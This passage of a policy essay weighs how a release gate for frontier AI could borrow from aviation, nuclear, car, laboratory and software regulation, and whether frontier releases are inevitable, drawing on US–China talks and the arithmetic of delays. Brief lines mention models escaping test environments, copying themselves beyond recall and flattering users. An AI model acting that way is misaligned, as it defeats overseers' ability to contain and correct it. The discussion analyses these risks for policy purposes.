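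*Certified Safe* counted two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than 10 million flights a year. Then, in January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Flying is still extremely safe, partly because investigators have spent decades studying wreckage and flight recorders. When they find a fault, the FAA can ground every aircraft of that type.

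### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a reactor's core will suffer serious damage. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each will happen, and multiply each frequency by the chance that the safety systems fail. They add up the results to get the core damage frequency.

Suppose a reactor loses outside electricity once in 20 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. Separately, a large pipe breaks once in 2,000 years, and the emergency cooling fails one time in 50. If all the failures are independent, the core damage frequency is

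(0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02) + (0.0005 × 0.02) = 0.00003 per year,

or about once in 33,000 years. Now suppose that one power cut in 500 comes with a flood that disables both generators. That adds 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001 per year and brings the total to about once in 7,700 years. One overlooked cause has made the reactor look more than four times as safe as it is. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

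*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) describes later complaints that risk assessments had produced much lower accident rates than the historical record, and that they had not predicted what happened at Fukushima. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for roughly 14,500 years in total, and five had suffered severe core damage at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 2,900 reactor-years. A member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) thought the first complaint was oversimplified, which seems fair because the reactors had very different designs. But the record is still a reason not to trust the calculations too much.

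Tegmark's figure of one meltdown in 10,000 years corresponds to an NRC goal, but US law doesn't require companies to meet it. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation*, the agency has applicants compare their designs with a goal of less than one core damage accident per 10,000 years, but describes its figures as "goals and not regulatory requirements". *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000) explains that the commission had told its staff not to use the goals for particular licensing decisions.

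Tegmark also said that companies must make the calculation before they start building, which is only partly right. A company that applies for a combined licence to build and operate a plant must carry out a risk assessment and describe the results. But under the older two-step process, a company can apply for a construction permit without one, according to NRC guidance. The NRC says the regulation for that process sets an expectation of "an extremely low probability" of accidents that release a lot of radioactive material, without giving a figure.

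The NRC (2026) announced a third process, called Part 53, in March. It requires an applicant's estimated risks to meet objectives that the NRC finds acceptable, again without giving a number (eCFR). In September, the NRC was still collecting comments on guidance about those objectives. Part 53 also drops an older safety test based on the failure of a single component, because the NRC expects an assessment of the whole plant to make it unnecessary. In aviation, the FAA has kept its own rule against single failures.

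So nuclear law is a poor precedent for putting a maximum probability of disaster into an AI law, since even a regulator with decades of data on pumps and valves has avoided doing so. It is a better precedent for requiring a company to explain why its product is safe. Under Part 53, applicants must "construct and defend a safety case", according to *Part 53* by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The applicant identifies what could go wrong and shows how the design would protect the public. An AI developer could do this too, but the regulator would have to judge many of the steps without reliable failure rates.

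The figure of one in 10,000 a year may also be too lenient for AI. If each of America's 94 or so reactors only just met the goal, the country could expect a core damage accident about once a century. People might accept that because a damaged core usually stays inside a containment building, and the NRC's goal is for containment to fail in fewer than about one in ten such accidents. If losing control of an AI system could kill everyone, the same annual risk would mean a 1% chance of extinction per century from a single system. AI has no containment method with a comparable record. A regulator can order a reactor to shut down but can't retrieve fallout, just as it couldn't retrieve an AI model that had already copied itself elsewhere.

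### Cars

Since the late 1960s, the US government has set safety standards for cars but let manufacturers certify that their cars comply. The standards describe tests that others can repeat, such as a braking test in which a car must stop from 100 kilometres per hour within 70 metres. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some cars to check that they comply, and can order a recall if it finds a dangerous defect. In the European Union, authorities must approve each type of car before it is sold.

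Self-certification works fairly well for cars because crashes are common and easy to measure. Around 40,000 people a year die on American roads. Engineers can test brakes, tyres and airbags separately, and a defect usually kills only a few people before someone notices the pattern.

Recalls can still be slow. American regulators recalled about 67 million Takata airbag inflators because they could explode and throw metal at the driver. The inflators killed at least 28 people in the US, and some owners still hadn't replaced theirs more than a decade after the first recalls. Software is easier to fix. When Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars in December 2023 over its driver-assistance system, it sent the software change wirelessly.

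A similar AI rule would let developers certify their own models against public tests, with large fines for false statements. This would be attractive to developers because it would delay releases less than waiting for a regulator's approval, but for the same reason it would be less useful to people who want to slow frontier releases. It would also need tests as clear as measuring a car's stopping distance, and nobody has such a test for loss of control over AI.

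### Laboratories

Biosafety rules apply to research, whether or not anyone plans to sell the result. American laboratories use four biosafety levels. At level 1, researchers can handle harmless microbes on an open bench. At level 4, which covers viruses such as Ebola, they work in sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply. The level depends on how easily a germ spreads, how badly it harms people and whether doctors can treat it. The levels are mainly guidance that funders and institutions enforce, but federal law separately requires laboratories to register before they handle the most dangerous germs and toxins.

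This approach could reduce the internal deployment gap, because a company would need safeguards before its staff used a dangerous model. Tegmark compared AI research with experiments on dangerous viruses and thought it inconsistent to regulate only the virus work. Ball replied that "it's very, very hard to just purely regulate bits". That objection is strong for a finished model that someone can copy, but weaker for frontier training, which needs a very large and visible data centre.

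Assigning levels would be harder for AI because a developer learns what a model can do only during or after training, whereas a virologist already knows from past outbreaks that Ebola is deadly. Anthropic adopted a version of the idea in 2023 with its AI Safety Levels, which called for stronger safeguards once tests showed that a model had certain abilities. But Anthropic wrote the thresholds and ran the tests itself.

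Laboratories also have accidents. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from an institute in Beijing and infected nine people, one of whom died. Health officials contained that outbreak by isolating patients, but nobody can recall a virus once it has spread widely. A laboratory can test its air filters and suits separately, but it can't safely test how fast a new virus would spread through a city. Most frontier AI developers don't depend on research grants that a funder could withdraw, so an AI rule would have to be law.

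### Software

Ball thinks general-purpose software is a better precedent than drugs or aircraft. He told Tegmark that computers and software have undoubtedly killed people, but the US usually doesn't regulate them directly, because they have so many uses. When Tegmark complained that sandwiches faced more regulation than superintelligence, Ball answered that inspectors regulate the restaurant that makes the sandwich but not the computers that help supply the ham.

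Regulators examine software that controls an aircraft or a medical device. Most other software goes on sale without approval, and the company sends out a patch when someone finds a fault. Programmers can test many parts separately and have decades of records on how programs fail. But patches don't always undo the damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted flights and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

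Rules for software are also tightening. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require most products with digital parts to meet security standards before sale, though most manufacturers will assess their own compliance.

Ball's comparison works best when a regulated person or business stands between the software and the harm. A regulator can punish a bank that uses a model to reject loan applications unfairly, but a criminal who uses a model to break into the bank has no licence that a regulator could take away. Ordinary software also does only a small part of the criminal's work. Mythos Preview found an unknown flaw in an operating system, which a spreadsheet can't do.

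### Recalling a frontier model

Most leading American developers run their best models on computers they control and give customers access over the internet. Others publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. Even if the hazard is the same on the day of release, mistakes are much harder to correct once the weights are published.

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can change it or switch it off for everyone. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the update made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. The developer can also search its records for misuse and learn from small incidents. It can test the filters around the model separately, and users can't remove them.

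Switching off a model doesn't undo what people have already done with it, such as writing malicious code. Thieves may have copied the weights, or a rival may have trained another model on its answers. Customers can also resist a withdrawal. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the model for paying customers within days. A developer might face the same pressure over a safety recall, particularly if hospitals or businesses depended on the model.

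A developer can't effectively recall model weights once people have downloaded them. In early 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers, and someone soon posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people continued to use and modify the model. A developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch. The developer also can't see most misuse, and users can remove safeguards with additional training. Testing a filter therefore offers little reassurance if people can run the model without it.

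Suppose a flaw allows one serious attack a month. If the developer serves the model itself and finds and fixes the flaw after three months, criminals carry out three attacks. If the weights are public and remain useful for three years, criminals carry out 36. To limit both models to the same expected harm, a regulator would have to hold the downloadable model to a standard 12 times as strict. The served model loses this advantage if a single attack is catastrophic, because a recall would come too late.

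Open weights have safety benefits too. Outside researchers can look inside the model and find problems its developer missed, and defenders can run it without sending private data to another company. But developers can't recall weights once they have published them. A sensible gate could let developers serve a new model first and publish the weights only after outsiders had studied it for some time.

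### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even a mature certification system can fail when the regulator depends on the company it regulates. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia the following March, killing a total of 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from one sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The FAA's rule against single failures should have prevented such a design, but it applies only to failures that could be catastrophic. Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS as less serious, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. Boeing also gave the software more power during development, and some of the FAA's safety engineers didn't know the full extent of the change.

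Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Delegation lets the agency use engineers who know the aircraft well, and the FAA would need a far larger staff without it. But those employees still worked for Boeing, which badly wanted to avoid costly simulator training for pilots moving from older 737s. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required that training. In a 2016 company survey of the employees who did certification work, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Congressional investigators found in 2020 that FAA managers had also sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts on other safety questions.

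This last finding fits regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The other findings suggest a regulator that knew too little and trusted the wrong assumptions. AI regulators would be vulnerable to both problems, since most experts on a new model work for its developer and earn far more than civil servants. A developer that rated the severity of its own risks could underrate them, as Boeing did, and exempt a model from the hardest tests.

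The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, later than many other regulators, and did not let it carry passengers again until late 2020. Congress passed a reform law that year. The FAA has since told manufacturers to document failures and pilots' expected response times more clearly. An AI law could start with similar protections by letting the regulator decide how severe a risk is, requiring notice of late changes, and stopping company managers from pressuring testers.

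### Rules that could shut out rivals

Capture could also make rules too strict for all but the largest companies. In May 2023 Sam Altman told senators that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of using fear to win regulations that would keep out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made a similar charge against Anthropic. Both critics had a stake in the debate. Meta was publishing the weights of its models, and Sacks was a technology investor serving an administration that opposed many AI rules.

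The charge is plausible because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. If testing and paperwork cost $30 million a year, a company with $30 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while one with $600 million spends 5%. A rule that required developers to be able to withdraw a model would effectively ban downloadable weights. That would reduce a real danger, but it would also help companies that mainly sell access to models they run on their own computers.

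Amodei replied to Sacks that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. This reply answers the complaint about small startups better than the one about medium-sized rivals or developers of open models. Amodei's later proposal for an aviation-style regulator also includes protections against political favouritism. Regulatory capture seems unlikely to be a plan the whole industry shares, since other AI companies and investors have paid for campaigns against strict rules.

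A company can sincerely fear AI and still profit from the rules it recommends, so its motives don't show whether a rule is good. Legislators can ask whether each requirement reduces a serious danger, and whether a smaller company could meet it at reasonable cost, perhaps with public money for testing. Having fewer competitors might reduce the pressure to race, but the remaining companies would have more money to train their next models.

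### The regimes side by side

A model that runs only on a company's servers is most like an aircraft or ordinary software, because the company can withdraw it quickly. A model with downloadable weights is closer to a laboratory virus, because its release cannot be undone. Reactor licences and laboratory rules apply before anyone builds a reactor or handles a dangerous virus, so they are better precedents for slowing all frontier development than rules that apply only when a product is sold.

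| | Check before sale or use | Measurable hazard | Data from past accidents | Parts testable separately | Recall possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Regulator approves each drug | Mostly, in trials | Yes | Partly | Yes, except doses already taken |
| Aircraft | Regulator certifies the design, factory, aircraft and airline | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes, by grounding the fleet |
| Nuclear reactors | Regulator licenses each plant | Partly | Few severe accidents, but many part failures | Yes | Shutdown only |
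| Cars (US) | Maker certifies its own compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but often slowly |
| Laboratory germs | Safeguards by level; registration for the most dangerous | Partly | Yes, for known germs | Safety equipment only | No, once widespread |
| General software (US) | Usually none | Depends on the use | Yes | Mostly | Usually, with a patch |
| Frontier model on the company's computers (US) | Disclosure in some states | Partly | A few small incidents | Filters, but not the model's knowledge | Mostly |
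| Frontier model with downloadable weights (US) | Disclosure in some states | Partly | Few, and harder to trace | Little value, since users can remove filters | No |

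## The argument that releases are inevitable

Critics of slowing AI argue that companies will build and release frontier systems whatever any one company, country or movement does. An aviation regulator can hold back a new airliner without worrying that a rival will carry passengers in an uncertified one, but these critics doubt that an AI regulator could ever be so confident. If the critics are right, stigma and safety standards can change who releases frontier systems first, but the public will eventually get the same systems anyway.

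### The premises and who holds them

The argument goes like this:

1. The most advanced AI promises so much money and military power that companies and governments won't give it up.
2. Several companies, in more than one country, can build it.
3. Nobody can make all of them stop together.
4. Methods spread and costs fall, so more developers can build a given system every year.
5. Holding back one developer therefore changes only who releases the system. The change may be for the worse, because the developers who give in to a campaign or obey a law are probably the careful ones.

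Some company leaders have for years described technological progress as inevitable. "Technology happens because it is possible," Sam Altman told the New York Times in 2019, in a line the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes in the newsletter Obsolete. Effective accelerationists, a Silicon Valley movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, argue that the laws of thermodynamics make human-level AI inevitable, and write in their manifesto that "this engine cannot be stopped."

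In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the method for building powerful AI is too simple to suppress, because such AI emerges almost by itself from enough data and computation. If one company held back, he argues, others would build the same thing "nearly as fast", and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going.

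The fullest defence of this argument is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), which compares humanity to a stream that will reach the bottom of a valley whatever barriers people put in its way. The three founded Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work, and their essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job there.

Many people who fear AI also accept the argument. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, written after a 12-week course on AI safety, Nate Sharpe complains that certain circles take the arrival of AGI (AI that matches the smartest people at essentially everything) for granted and discuss only when it will come and how to make it safe.

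### Some day, soon and this month

"Inevitable" can mean three things: that someone will build a certain kind of AI some day, that someone will build it soon, or that a particular company will release a particular model this month. People often offer evidence for the first claim as if it supported the third. Borretti (2026) points out in *On Inevitability* that almost anything will happen over a long enough future, including human extinction, and that nobody takes the certainty of dying some day as a reason to die today. Borretti proposes saying "*n*-inevitable", where *n* is a number of years, so that people have to commit to a date.

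The historical evidence in the Mechanize essay mostly supports the first claim. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Such coincidences suggest that no single inventor is essential once the groundwork exists. But the gap between one inventor and the next can still be long compared with a delay in releasing an AI model. In another of the essay's examples, Hans von Ohain's jet engine first flew in 1939 and Frank Whittle's, developed separately, first flew in 1941. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

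They accept that barriers can delay a technology, which is most of what someone who only wants slower releases needs them to concede. They still object that delay would be a mistake, because full automation would bring medical cures and enormous wealth. That may be true, but it is an argument about costs and benefits, which people would have to weigh even if nothing were inevitable.

The third claim is the weakest because a few executives choose a release date and can change it, as several have. Amodei's version is harder to dismiss because it concerns short periods. If other companies would build the same system nearly as fast, holding it back would achieve little. How fast they would build it depends on how far behind they are and whether the same rule applies to them.

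### Are the rewards too large to refuse?

Amodei expects AI to earn trillions of dollars a year and calls it "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will struggle to restrain it at all. Borretti answers that the prize is an illusion for superintelligence, because people would lose control of it and would not own the wealth it created.

Someone who believed this would have no reason to race, but many developers only partly believe it. Suppose a company would make $100 billion from a system but thinks there is a 5% chance that the system kills everyone. The company still expects to make $95 billion, and most of the people it endangers own none of its shares. The reply also doesn't apply to the next ordinary model, which will earn money from customers long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

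Borretti adds that rich societies often give up valuable technologies, such as nuclear power. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal and gas do the same job. They think nuclear weapons are a better test because nothing else comes close to their power, and they note that many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They treat human cloning as a weak counterexample because a country that cloned people would wait decades for any advantage.

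The reply about substitutes is good, and it matches past cases of restraint. But the record on nuclear weapons is more mixed than the Mechanize essay suggests. Borretti notes that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons. None of them built any, and only nine countries have them today. Some of the countries that held back were relying on an ally's weapons, and the strongest powers never gave up their own. The precedent suggests that governments can limit how many countries have a very powerful technology, but it gives little hope that the leading countries will stop.

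Climate change is another test of the argument. In an essay arguing that nobody can stop AGI, Oblinger writes that decades of warnings have slowed the damage to the climate without ending it, because countries and companies rarely sacrifice profit or power except under extreme pressure. But Oblinger also thinks emissions would stop overnight if everyone knew for certain that the next increase would end all life. If Oblinger is right, the size of the reward matters less than how sure people are of the danger. Slowing is also a realistic outcome, which is all some supporters of a gate want.

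### How many developers could take the leader's place

Borretti doubts that releases are inevitable when they depend on so few people. Borretti counts effectively two frontier companies, both in the same city. They have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move the frontier slightly forward, and a lone genius with a laptop could not replace them. The same researchers move between the leading labs, and the labs adopt the same methods in the same years.

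More than two companies are probably at the frontier, since Google's best models compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. More importantly, the inevitability argument requires only one close rival. If OpenAI would release a similar model a month after Anthropic, then persuading Anthropic alone to wait would delay the arrival of such a model by a month.

But the three leading developers are all American, so one government could make them all wait. The second premise mostly supports Tegmark's view that companies in a race need a common rule. Amodei seems to agree, since he would use a shared legal framework to handle the race between companies in democracies. His phrase "fundamentally untenable" applies mainly to competition between countries.

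Critics of Mechanize have objected to its picture of humanity as a passive stream. Kulveit, writing on the forum LessWrong, accepts that humanity is not very coordinated now but thinks it is becoming more so, and that a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose its technologies. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, claims more modestly that people can influence which technologies arrive first. Even if a dangerous ability and a defence against it are both bound to arrive, the order matters a lot. A gate could help the defence arrive first without having to stop anything permanently.

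### Could the United States and China stop together?

Amodei sees no way to persuade authoritarian governments to stop, because AI is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement. Tegmark told CNBC (2024) that China's government would have an incentive not to build AGI "even if the U.S. didn't exist," because it wants to stay in control. He says that Elon Musk warned Chinese officials that a superintelligence would end up running China instead of the Communist Party, and that China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later.

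The anecdote is weak evidence because China had published a draft of its generative AI rules in April 2023, before Musk's visit at the end of May, and had regulated recommendation algorithms the year before. The motive is still plausible, since the Chinese government cares enough about control that it already requires chatbots to register before launch. But the motive applies only to systems that officials think they can't control. A government can fear superintelligence and still want its companies to build the world's best model this year. It might also trust its own engineers to control a system that would frighten outsiders.

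Tegmark called an AGI race "a suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), a reply to a proposal that Congress fund such a project. Whether countries would stop racing, as he hopes, depends on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose a country gains 10 points by overtaking the other and loses 10 by falling behind, and each country loses 100 in a catastrophe. If both stop, both score zero.

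If a government thinks racing alone carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, it expects 10 − 5 = 5 points from doing so. That is better than zero, so it will race even if its rival stops. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

If the government puts the risk at 20%, racing alone gives it 10 − 20 = −10 points, so it would rather stop as long as its rival does too. But suppose the rival races anyway, and joining would raise the risk from 20% to 25%. Staying out gives −10 − 20 = −30 and joining gives −25, so the government will join even though it thinks the race is a terrible idea. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will stop if it is sure the other has.

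Sharpe rightly notes that nobody knows which of these games the US and China are playing. In the first, an agreement needs penalties strong enough to cancel the gain from cheating, while in the second it mainly needs a way for each side to check what the other is doing. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, seems to have the second in mind. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argues that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit it. This holds for governments that share his estimate of the danger, but a government that expects to control the system would see the prohibition as giving up an advantage.

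Sharpe concedes that AI development would be harder to monitor than missile silos or atmospheric nuclear tests, and that the same chips and data can serve both harmless and dangerous projects. Inspectors could at least start with the large data centres that frontier training needs.

### What governments have agreed so far

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House on 24 September 2026. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the US and China should ensure that AI "is always under human control". The same day, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", apparently meaning without new guardrails. Judging by these statements, Washington was more reluctant than Beijing to accept limits, the opposite of what the argument about China predicts. But Xi's statement doesn't commit China to anything specific, and China has an interest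 in appearing cooperative because it has complained about American controls on chip exports.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they also promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text says "super intelligence" where the Chinese text says "AI" because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as the name for the whole technology. The wording doesn't mean they discussed a limit on superintelligence in Tegmark's sense.

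Trump and Xi went a little further in November. They agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report. Udinmwen (2026) adds, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side has explained how it would work. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI, in which he wants American labs to keep their lead.

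So the third premise holds for now. The two countries can agree on steps that require little sacrifice from either, but they have not agreed to delay any model. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, gives the usual reason in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but each sees AI as valuable in competing with the other, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

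Britain is trying to bring in more countries. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a Manchester Compact on AI for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which Britain will lead in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
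- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The G20 includes both the US and China, so the Compact would cover every country with a frontier developer. But as announced, it resembles a set of transparency rules. It would let independent experts check a developer, though the announcement doesn't mention any power to stop a release. The UK's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of possible standards, which might change this.

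Timing is another problem. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Burnham hopes countries will sign in November 2027, but he warned that AI able to build better AI without people had come much closer in recent months. Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Browne instead recommends that Britain first ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition. A British ban would not stop the leading American companies, although it could affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London. But it would show other governments that Britain was willing to accept the drawbacks of a ban,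 which matters if they are waiting for another country to act first.

### Slowing China without its agreement

Amodei calls slowing down untenable, but his January essay also contains a plan for it. Democracies would deny authoritarian countries advanced chips and the machines that make them. This would put the democracies a few years ahead, and they could use some of that lead to build AI more carefully.

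The US already has export controls on chips, and according to AsiaOne, it tightened them in November 2026 to restrict Chinese access to chips in data centres abroad. Bessent said in an interview that China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind". He has an interest in presenting the controls as a success, but if he is right, the US could gate releases for several months without China catching up. According to the same interview, China has ordered few of the second-tier chips that the US still lets it buy, because it is trying to build its own. Controls that slow Chinese companies now may therefore make them independent later, and they probably don't make China's government more willing to sign a treaty.

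Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. This is plausible for rules that require tests and paperwork alongside normal development. A rule that delayed every American model by six months would be a much heavier burden, and its effect would depend on how far behind Chinese developers were.

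### Falling costs and open weights

Good evidence supports the fourth premise. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today will cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Some costs have fallen faster. In January 2025, answering questions on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

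These figures measure the cost of running a model, but a new competitor must first train one. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halved the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months. If that continued, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years and 1.6 × 10²⁴ in four. A law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would soon miss new models as capable as the ones it was written for. To cover them, legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the law would apply to more and more companies.

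Barnett and colleagues cite encryption as a precedent for a failed attempt to restrict a technology. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and tried to restrict it, but gave up within about five years as the software spread over the internet. Open models, whose weights can be downloaded, can spread in the same way. The best ones now come from Chinese companies. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. A year earlier it had found lags of five to 22 months on various tests. Benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the trailing models, since developers can train a model for well-known tests, so the lag in everyday work is probably longer.

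Falling costs make old abilities cheap, but they don't necessarily bring followers closer to the frontier, because the leaders use the same improved methods and also spend more each year. Some followers also train their models on the outputs of the leaders' released models, or copy methods that a release has shown to work, so a delay at the frontier could delay them too. The fourth premise is therefore a strong reason to think that nobody can keep a given ability scarce for a decade, but a much weaker reason to think that nobody can do so for six months.

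### When belief in inevitability makes itself true

Sharpe writes of the claim that countries can't coordinate: "Assuming impossibility is self-fulfilling." The assurance game shows how this could happen. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, a government should stop if it thinks its rival will stop and race if it thinks its rival will race. If the rival stops with probability *x*, stopping gives an expected score of −30(1 − *x*), and racing gives −10*x* − 25(1 − *x*). Stopping is better if *x* is more than one third.

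Suppose each government thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will stop. Both race, and each takes the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. If each had put the chance at 50%, both would have stopped, and that belief would have seemed just as well founded. This is why the essay Keep the Future Human calls the inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate".

Optimism about cooperation doesn't always prevent a race. If the governments put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, they will race regardless of what they expect each other to do. Only evidence of danger, or a penalty for racing, would change their decision.

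Borretti describes how the belief affects people in different roles. An executive who thinks superintelligence is coming anyway concludes that their company must build it first, even if its current models keep escaping from their test environments. A security official sees a race that the country has to win. A safety researcher looks for a way to make superintelligence safe and may never ask what to do if there isn't one.

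The AI Now Institute thinks that the story also benefits the people who tell it. If AGI is always just over the horizon, investors keep paying for data centres, and governments have "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI affects their citizens. The institute also blames people who warn of extinction for encouraging the race by describing AI as all-powerful. These benefits are a reason to check the story before basing policy on it, but they don't show that it is false. A company can profit from a true prediction, and Mechanize would presumably hire engineers to automate jobs even if its founders were wrong about history.

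The leaders have not always acted as their argument predicts. ABC News reports that in September 2026, eight months after writing that substantially slowing AI was untenable, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown, while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Altman scaled back OpenAI's development the same month and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". These announcements don't prove that a long pause would hold. But each company was willing to slow down even though its closest rival might have taken advantage, which is inconsistent with a strict version of the argument.

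### What a six-month gate would delay

Suppose the leading developer finishes a model today and a gate holds it for six months. A rival will have an equally capable model in three months. If the rival is exempt, the public gets that capability in three months, so the gate has delayed it by three months. If the gate also covers the rival, the rival can't release its model until month nine, so the leader releases first, in month six, and the delay is six months.

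In general, if a rival is exempt from the gate, the capability is delayed only by the rival's lag or the length of the gate, whichever is shorter. A gate that covers everyone delays the capability by its full length. The table also includes an intermediate case, where the rival faces only a two-month check.

| Rival's lag | Rival exempt | Rival faces a two-month check | Rival faces the same six-month gate |
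|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

When several rivals are exempt from a gate, the closest one limits how long the gate can delay a capability. Suppose two other American companies are one and three months behind the leader, and a Chinese company is seven months behind. A six-month gate on the leader alone would delay the capability by one month. Applying it to all three American companies would delay the capability by the full six months, and including China would add nothing. If the gate on the American companies lasted a year, the Chinese model would arrive after seven months, and only an agreement with China could secure the other five. A national law can therefore gain some months without China's cooperation, though probably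 not years.

The real delay could be longer or shorter than these figures. If the exempt rival has to copy the leader's released model, it won't be ready until three months after that release, so the gate delays the capability by the full six months. But a rival that expects the leader to be held up might hire more people and work faster, which would shorten the delay. The table also shows only when the public gets the capability, and the leader's own staff could use the model throughout.

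The exempt rival in the example would have released its model in month three anyway, so the gate doesn't cause a worse company to release a model. But it removes the leader's competing product until month six, so customers and their money go to the rival. This does harm if the rival is careless, and the harm grows if the same thing happens with every generation and the rival can pay for a larger model each time. A gate that also covers the close rivals avoids most of this harm, but in practice it has to be a law rather than one company's voluntary policy.

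### What a few months could buy

Software repairs are the clearest use of a short delay. Mythos Preview's partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in its first weeks. Suppose maintainers get such a list on the first day and can fix half of the remaining flaws each month:

| Months of delay | Flaws fixed | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 8,750 | 1,250 |
| 6 | about 9,840 | about 160 |

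Most of the fixing happens early, so if an exempt rival cuts the delay from six months to three, the maintainers still fix almost nine-tenths of what they would have fixed in six. The delay helps only if the developer lets the maintainers use the model, or at least tells them about the flaws it found. The flaws that remain may also be the most dangerous, since some old equipment never gets an update.

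Three months is also enough for some outside testing. METR's recent assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. But even Pfizer's emergency Covid vaccine took almost 11 months from the start of work to reach its first patients outside trials, so a six-month delay would not protect people from a new germ unless work had already begun. Laws usually take longer. The EU's AI Act came into force more than three years after the European Commission proposed it. A delay of a few months is therefore most useful to people who already have a plan and the authority to carry it out. If governments wait for a dangerous model before they start writing rules, the delay will probably end before they finish.

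## Frontier releases that were held back, and for how long

Companies and governments have held back several leading AI models since 2019. Most delays ended within ten weeks, and none was used to enforce a published safety standard for release.

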